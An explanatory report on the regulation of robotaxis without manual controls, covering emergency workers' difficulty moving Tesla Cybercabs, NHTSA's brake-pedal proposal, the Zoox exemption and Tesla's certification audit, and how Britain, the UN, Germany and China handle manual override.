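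A car is hardest to move when it has no power in its low-voltage battery, which runs the touchscreen, door locks and lights. The parking brake then comes on and nobody can push the car. The battery is 48-volt, so the usual 12-volt jump starter won't work. After a collision, Tesla advises against restoring the power because this could start a fire. That leaves a tow truck, which must carry the car with all four tyres off the ground because the motor can generate electricity and overheat if the wheels spin.

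Responders may also cause this problem themselves. They cut a damaged electric car's power cables to make it safer to work on, but cutting all power to a Cybercab disables the screen and the shift into Neutral. If the car is blocking an ambulance and poses little risk of fire, they would do better to move it before cutting the power.

### What the Austin firefighters want

Matthew McElearney of the Austin Fire Department argued in a September 2026 interview with NBC that federal regulators should require steering wheels in self-driving cars. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, reports the interview and calls McElearney the department's chief, while Axios Austin calls him a captain. These were one official's remarks, not a formal department statement, though they are often described as the position of Texas firefighters in general.

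McElearney objected that the touchscreen needs power, limits the car's speed and takes some training or finesse to use. He worried that someone would try to roll the car slowly with their fingertips "and then it zigs when it's supposed to zag". Firefighters may also be wearing gloves or have dust and sweat on their hands, and a crash may have damaged the car. Any of these problems could delay them when they need the road clear.

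Wilkins's article includes no reply from Tesla. Chemello's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (2026) notes that the company did give Austin's emergency workers time to learn about the car before the launch. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (2026) reports that they had completed training by the end of September. Training addresses only part of McElearney's complaint, because it doesn't make a screen work with wet gloves.

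His point about gloves and dirty hands is a good argument for physical controls, but a joystick or large buttons would solve that problem as well as a steering wheel. His point about the loss of power is a weaker argument for a wheel. In the test Cybercabs that have one, the wheel and pedals are electronic, with no mechanical link to the tyres or brakes, so they would presumably stop working along with the screen. A rule that required only "a steering wheel" could leave firefighters with one that does nothing in a car without power.

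The best reason to keep an ordinary steering wheel is that people already know how to use it. A firefighter who has never seen a particular robotaxi can still drive it if it has normal controls. If every maker has a different procedure, thousands of people must learn systems they may use once a year. Cities also differ in how prepared they are. The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that police and firefighters in San Antonio had received training and quick-reference guidance on automated vehicles, while Dallas was still working out its procedures.

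Tesla can reduce the number of rescues in other ways. According to The Autopian, Tesla designed the Cybercab to respond to emergency workers' hand signals, follow paths marked by cones and pull over for a vehicle with its siren on. If these features work reliably, an officer can often wave the car out of the way. They won't help when the car has broken down or misunderstood the officer.

### How police move a Waymo

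On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in downtown Austin. A Waymo taxi blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance took another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune. Local officials said the delay hadn't significantly affected the emergency response.

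The steering wheel clearly helped, but the officer didn't act alone. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, reports that the officer could be heard telling an operator that the car had to move. Waymo's staff can authorise police to drive its cars manually, so this procedure too may depend on reaching the company. Once authorised, the officer can use the car's controls without needing an explanation.

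| | Waymo taxi with a steering wheel | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Who allows manual movement | Waymo's staff | Tesla's staff, after seeing identification |
| What the officer uses | Ordinary wheel and pedals | Touchscreen joystick |
| Speed once unlocked | Enough to drive to a nearby garage | Low |
| Example | Moved within a minute and a half of the officer's arrival | No published timing |

One quick recovery doesn't show how long recoveries usually take, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many cars police had to move or how long each one took. Austin recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars between 2023 and March 2026, but these included collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police directions, as well as blocked traffic.

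Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had earlier given Austin's emergency workers a phone number and instructions for taking control of its cars, which also had steering wheels. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) found from fire department reports that these measures did not work smoothly. The Waymo recovery was probably quick because Austin's police had a working procedure as well as a steering wheel.

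### A control that works only for recovery

McElearney wants emergency workers to be able to move a stopped car, which doesn't require letting passengers take over a moving one. A recovery control can stay locked until the car has stopped, require identification, and limit the car to walking pace or a little more. Misusing it would do less damage than misusing a full override, because a car at 5 mph has 1/169 of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. Even a slow car can still crush someone against a wall.

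This control could be a steering wheel that folds away, a joystick that responders plug in, or a better version of Tesla's touchscreen. A regulator could therefore require a result instead of a particular part, for example that a firefighter wearing gloves, with only brief training, can move the car 50 metres within two minutes of reaching it. Testers could try this on a slope, in rain and with a cracked screen.

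They should also try it with no mobile signal. Tesla's remote movement and its identity check both need a connection to the company, so a single network failure could disable both and also prevent staff from unlocking the touchscreen. A physical key held at fire stations would avoid this, but a thief could steal or copy it. Keeping the speed limit on the control would at least make it harder for a thief to escape in the car.

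Neither a joystick nor an electronic steering wheel can move a car that has no power. If the car had an outside socket that accepted the equipment fire engines already carry, firefighters could use it to release the parking brake and power the steering for a short push. If crash damage made it dangerous to connect any power, they would still have to wait for a tow truck or drag the car clear.

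## What the law requires

McElearney was right to take his request for steering wheels to the federal government. Federal regulators set standards for how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers and decide who may operate vehicles on their roads. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin couldn't require a steering wheel on its own. The decision belongs to NHTSA, which writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

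None of these standards seems to require a steering wheel outright. According to CCJ's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, NHTSA has confirmed that none requires an accelerator pedal either. Cars without manual controls conflict mainly with rules about other parts, which were written on the assumption that somebody would be driving.

### A foot brake in a car nobody drives

The clearest example is FMVSS 135, the 1995 brake standard for cars and other light vehicles. Under it, the service brakes (the ones that slow a moving car) "shall be activated by means of a foot control." The parking brake needs a hand or foot control.

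Much of the rest of the standard specifies how well a car must perform. In the basic test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s². A driverless car can do this as well as any other, but the tester must press the brake pedal with a force of between 65 and 500 newtons, so the test can't be done as written on a car with no pedal.

Google asked NHTSA about this in 2015. In its February 2016 reply, the agency was willing to treat Google's software as the driver under several standards, but not to waive the foot control requirement through interpretation. To omit the foot control, Google would need either an exemption or a formal change to the rule.

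Other standards cause similar problems with mirrors, windshield wipers and turn signals that cancel as the steering wheel straightens. In a Federal Register notice (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that it had written many standards around hardware from the 1970s or 1980s. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), it had already asked the public how to test cars without manual controls.

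### Makers certify their own cars

In the US, a carmaker certifies that a new model meets every applicable standard and can then sell it without government approval. NHTSA investigates if it has doubts. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Self-certification lets companies move quickly, but a disputed car may already be carrying passengers when NHTSA starts investigating.

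A maker whose car doesn't comply can apply for a temporary exemption, usually called a Part 555 exemption after the regulation that governs it. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the application must meet one of four statutory grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law.

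The ground Zoox used requires a maker to show that complying would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as compliant cars. In practice, this lets NHTSA compare whole vehicles instead of individual parts, so a car may lack a required pedal if the rest of its design makes up for it.

Insurance Journal (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year. That is enough for a taxi service in a few cities but far too few for mass production. Companies therefore have a strong reason to argue that their cars already comply.

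### California's 2015 draft and its reversal

California made the most direct attempt to require a steering wheel. In December 2015 its Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules for selling self-driving cars to the public. The draft required each car to have a steering wheel and pedals, and a licensed driver with a special certificate to be inside, ready to take control. It excluded driverless cars because the department thought manufacturers needed more experience testing them first.

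Google, whose prototype had neither a wheel nor pedals, objected that the department's 2015 draft, which required a driver, would shut out people who can't drive. Consumer Watchdog, a California campaign group, supported the requirement on safety grounds. Both positions were reasonable, since there was hardly any public evidence at the time about cars operating with nobody on board. A permanent requirement would have been harder to justify.

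California dropped its steering wheel requirement in later drafts. The rules that took effect in April 2018 let companies test and deploy cars with no driver and no manual controls if the cars meet the federal standards or have a federal exemption. This leaves NHTSA to decide whether cars need a steering wheel. Driverless tests also require a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. By 2024, according to techyes (2024), California was letting Zoox's vehicles operate in a limited area of Foster City.

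### The 2022 rule on protecting occupants

NHTSA began by changing its standards for protecting people in a crash. Many of them treated the front left seat as the driver's seat, with a steering wheel in front of it. In March 2022 the agency updated 13 of these standards so that, in a car without manual controls, the front left seat counts as a passenger seat and needs the same protection.

This change left the rules on brakes, mirrors and lights as they were, so a car with no brake pedal was still unlawful. Some news reports wrongly described the change as the end of the requirement for human controls.

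The rule's most important legacy is probably its definition of "manually operated driving controls". Roughly, these are controls placed so that an occupant can use them to steer the car or manage its speed continuously, in real time. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, calls the definition the "linchpin" of the changes that followed. NHTSA can now use it to limit part of a standard written for drivers to cars that have these controls. In March 2026, for example, it proposed dropping the gear display requirement for cars without them (Federal Register, 2026).

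### The 2026 proposal on brake pedals

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed to do the same with FMVSS 135. The main changes are for cars without manual controls, but a few would affect ordinary cars too. For example, parking brakes would no longer have to be the friction type.

| | Current standard | Proposed for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes | A foot control | A system on board the car |
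| Parking brake | A hand or foot control | A system on board the car |
| Test input | Force on the pedal | A signal to the brakes that the maker specifies |
| Stopping distance | Set limits | The same limits |
| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |

A company could not rely on a braking signal that comes only from outside the car, so a remote driver could never be the sole means of stopping it. The proposal would also keep the requirement that the parking brake stay on by purely mechanical means and hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes. This stops a car without power from rolling away, but it also makes the car harder for firefighters to move. For a car as heavy as the Cybercab, the brake must resist about 2,700 newtons, nearly 20 times the force needed to keep the same car rolling on level ground.

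Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, gave the basic argument on CNBC in July, saying that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle that no human will ever drive (quoted in Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*). Sidley adds a safety argument, pointing out that a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident and override a system that was driving properly. Supporters of override would answer that a passenger could also press it for a good reason, and the proposal doesn't use crash data to compare the two cases.

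Cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet all existing requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. A Waymo taxi with a steering wheel must therefore also have a brake pedal, even though its passengers may use neither.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing and law enforcement officials, asked NHTSA to wait. In its comment, AAMVA (2026) argued that passengers and emergency workers need manual brakes when a car has broken down or during an emergency. This argument is stronger for passengers in a moving car than for firefighters, who usually need to move a car that has already stopped and can't do that with a brake pedal.

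AAMVA's other objection is harder to answer. NHTSA wrote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to make a car stop, or how the car should respond. Waymo and Tesla give passengers a way to stop the car, but a company could meet the proposed standard without one. NHTSA plans to use its power over safety defects for now and address this in future standards. A pull-over request would be fairly easy to require because it carries little of the risk of a full override.

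NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August. The Next Web expected the agency to adopt the change before the end of 2026. Until it does, the foot-control requirement remains in force.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox first took the route Tesla has now chosen, announcing that it had certified its own robotaxi as compliant, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023. Ashraf (2026), in *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*, reports that an inspection in December 2024 found apparent failures to comply. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had told reporters that putting these vehicles on public roads broke federal law.

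In August 2025, NHTSA closed its investigation and Zoox dropped its claim that its vehicles complied. NHTSA also gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, which Gullapalli (2025) describes in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles*. NHTSA never formally ruled that Brooks was right, but the exemption is the kind of permission he thought Zoox had needed from the start.

Later that month, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA (2026) granted it after about 11 months, on July 30, 2026. Until July 31, 2028, the vehicle is exempt from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles over two years, but NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely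 Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* puts it at 2,500 a year, or up to 5,000 in total.

The exemption doesn't require anyone on board who can drive. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, another law firm's summary, describes the main conditions:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
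- Zoox must report crashes promptly and disclose major software releases. It must also send monthly figures on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can change or withdraw the authorisation, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

These conditions show that NHTSA was surer of Zoox's equipment than of its driving software. Morrison told Reuters, in an interview carried by Aletihad (2026), that the equipment exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the system would drive appropriately. NHTSA could compare Zoox's brakes with those of a compliant vehicle, but there is no federal driving standard to compare the software with.

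In *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026), the American Council of the Blind backed the petition because its members can't use manual controls and want to travel independently. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw supported it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that exemptions help keep the country ahead in the industry. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the vehicle is safe.

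TTD (2026), the transport unions' federation, asked NHTSA to reject the application, saying Zoox had not supplied comprehensive, transparent and verifiable evidence. If NHTSA approved it anyway, the federation wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times. The unions have jobs to protect, but their complaint about evidence is fair, because Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential and outsiders could read only redacted versions. The final conditions only partly meet the demand for operational control, because a remote assistant advises a car but does not control it.

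Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and consumer and health groups, has long opposed large exemptions from the federal standards. It wants NHTSA to set binding minimum performance requirements for these systems before companies deploy them widely. NHTSA is instead already removing hardware requirements, while the consortium it is funding to help develop the first performance standards has three years to do its work. Regulators would reply that exemptions produce the data those standards need. That argument is reasonable for a capped fleet with close reporting, but weaker once the standards change and makers no longer need an exemption.

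Reason, a libertarian magazine, also criticises the framework from the opposite direction, warning that building it to evolve with Zoox's technology could favour Zoox over later entrants.

### The audit of the Cybercab

Tesla didn't apply for an exemption. It told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with every applicable standard. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) links this position to the company's plan to build millions of the cars.

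NHTSA opened an audit on September 3, 2026, the day the taxi service began. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 cars, which it describes as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards didn't apply.

A week later, the agency sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which a company officer had to answer under oath. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes the most pointed ones.

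| Request | What NHTSA wanted to know |
|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Whether a person can drive the car with temporary controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it, and how removing them would be lawful |
| 9 | Anything suggesting that the car does not comply, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid |
| 19 | How a car without a brake pedal satisfies the foot-control requirement |

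The requests suggest two possible defences for Tesla. One is that a rule about a driver's foot doesn't apply to a car with no driver. NHTSA's 2016 reply to Google counts heavily against this, and so does the current proposal, because there would be little need to remove a requirement that didn't apply.

Or Tesla might have certified the car with pedals temporarily attached and then removed them, though the order doesn't establish that it did. Federal law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment, and this seems comparable to certifying a car with seat belts and removing them before delivery. Tesla could reply that, unlike seat belts, pedals protect nobody in a car that no one drives. That may well be right, but it would be a reason to change the rule and wouldn't show that Tesla had complied with it.

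The Cybercab's touchscreen joystick for emergency workers lets someone sitting in the car steer and control speed in real time, which sounds much like the 2022 definition of manual controls. If the joystick counts, the Cybercab would still need a brake pedal under the proposed standard. Tesla could answer that its staff keep the joystick locked during normal service. A regulator that wanted every robotaxi to have a recovery control would need to settle this question first, or it might accidentally require a full set of pedals too.

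Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla replied but marked the entire file as confidential business information, so the public can't see which argument it made. NHTSA appears not to have announced a finding by early December.

A new brake standard wouldn't settle the audit, because a car must meet the standards in force when it was built. If NHTSA finds that the existing cars don't comply, it can require a recall and seek fines. It could instead exempt them under a rule announced alongside the Zoox exemption, which covers vehicles already built. Tesla would then have to accept the cap on the number of exempt vehicles, at least until the standards change. NHTSA supports removing the requirements that stand in Tesla's way, but insists that they apply until it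 has removed them.

### Britain, the United Nations, Germany and China

Other governments have mostly tied manual controls to the role of the person on board, instead of working through the car part by part.

| Rules | Manual controls | Person able to take over | Required safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | A brake pedal, unless the car is exempt | Not required | Braking and crash protection, but not yet driving |
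| UK, with a user-in-charge | Needed in practice | Yes, in the car | Driving as safe as a careful and competent person's |
| UK, no user-in-charge | Not required | No, but a licensed operator is responsible | The same |
| UN draft on automated driving | Only if the system relies on a person | Only if the system relies on one | A documented case that the system is safe |
| Germany, 2017 law | Yes | Yes, in the driver's seat | The system must be able to obey traffic law |
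| Germany, 2021 law | Not required | No, but a person supervises from elsewhere | The car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself |
| Shenzhen, below full automation | Yes | Yes | Set by technical standards |
| Shenzhen, full automation | Not required | Not required | Set by technical standards, in areas the police choose |

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a car as self-driving only if nobody needs to watch it or the road in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car therefore can't qualify, however capable it is. The Act also distinguishes features that have a "user-in-charge" from those that don't.

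A user-in-charge is someone who sits where they could take control of the car but isn't driving it. They can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they must stay fit to drive and respond to a takeover request. The car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond. Someone who takes control without being asked becomes the driver again and takes on a driver's legal responsibility. The law therefore allows override but gives people a reason to hesitate before using it.

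If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as a breakdown. The Act does not require a steering wheel, and passengers have no duty to drive. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

**United Nations** rules used to come closer to requiring manual override than they do now. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A 2016 amendment allowed automated systems if they met UN technical rules or if the driver could override them or switch them off. Another amendment, in force since July 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy the driver requirement if it complies with national law. Regulation 157, which includes a takeover sequence, still requires a person in the driver's seat.

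In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation that covers self-driving systems with and without a person who can take over. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The maker must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Inspectors examine both the safety case and the company's safety management, and the maker must monitor the cars once they are on the road. This approach can work for cars with or without a steering wheel, but it depends on inspectors being able to find the weak points in a maker's case.

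**Germany** has laws for both models. Its 2017 law covers cars with a driver, who may look away from the road but must remain ready to take over. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time, so the car must have working manual controls.

Germany's 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch the system off and authorise a manoeuvre when the car is stuck. The car must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. If it refuses, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition. The authorisation is therefore a request that the car may refuse, but it comes from trained staff and not from a passenger. Both kinds of request have the same weakness when the car has misread the road, because the car judges whether the manoeuvre is safe.

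**China** regulates these cars through national and local rules. The draft traffic law that Huang described covers liability but not steering wheels. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, require cars with conditional or high automation (roughly Levels 3 and 4) to have a manual driving mode, the controls for it, and a driver. Fully automated cars need none of these, but they may run without a driver only on roads that the traffic police have designated.

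The transport ministry's 2023 national guidance makes a similar distinction for taxis. Fully automated ones may operate with a remote safety officer instead of one on board if the city government agrees, and each remote officer may supervise no more than three vehicles.

Full automation in Shenzhen's regulations corresponds roughly to Level 5. No company sells such a system, so the exception for cars without a steering wheel doesn't yet apply to any car outside special trials. A Level 4 taxi would still need manual controls, even if it could operate safely without them in its service area, because it can't drive itself everywhere.
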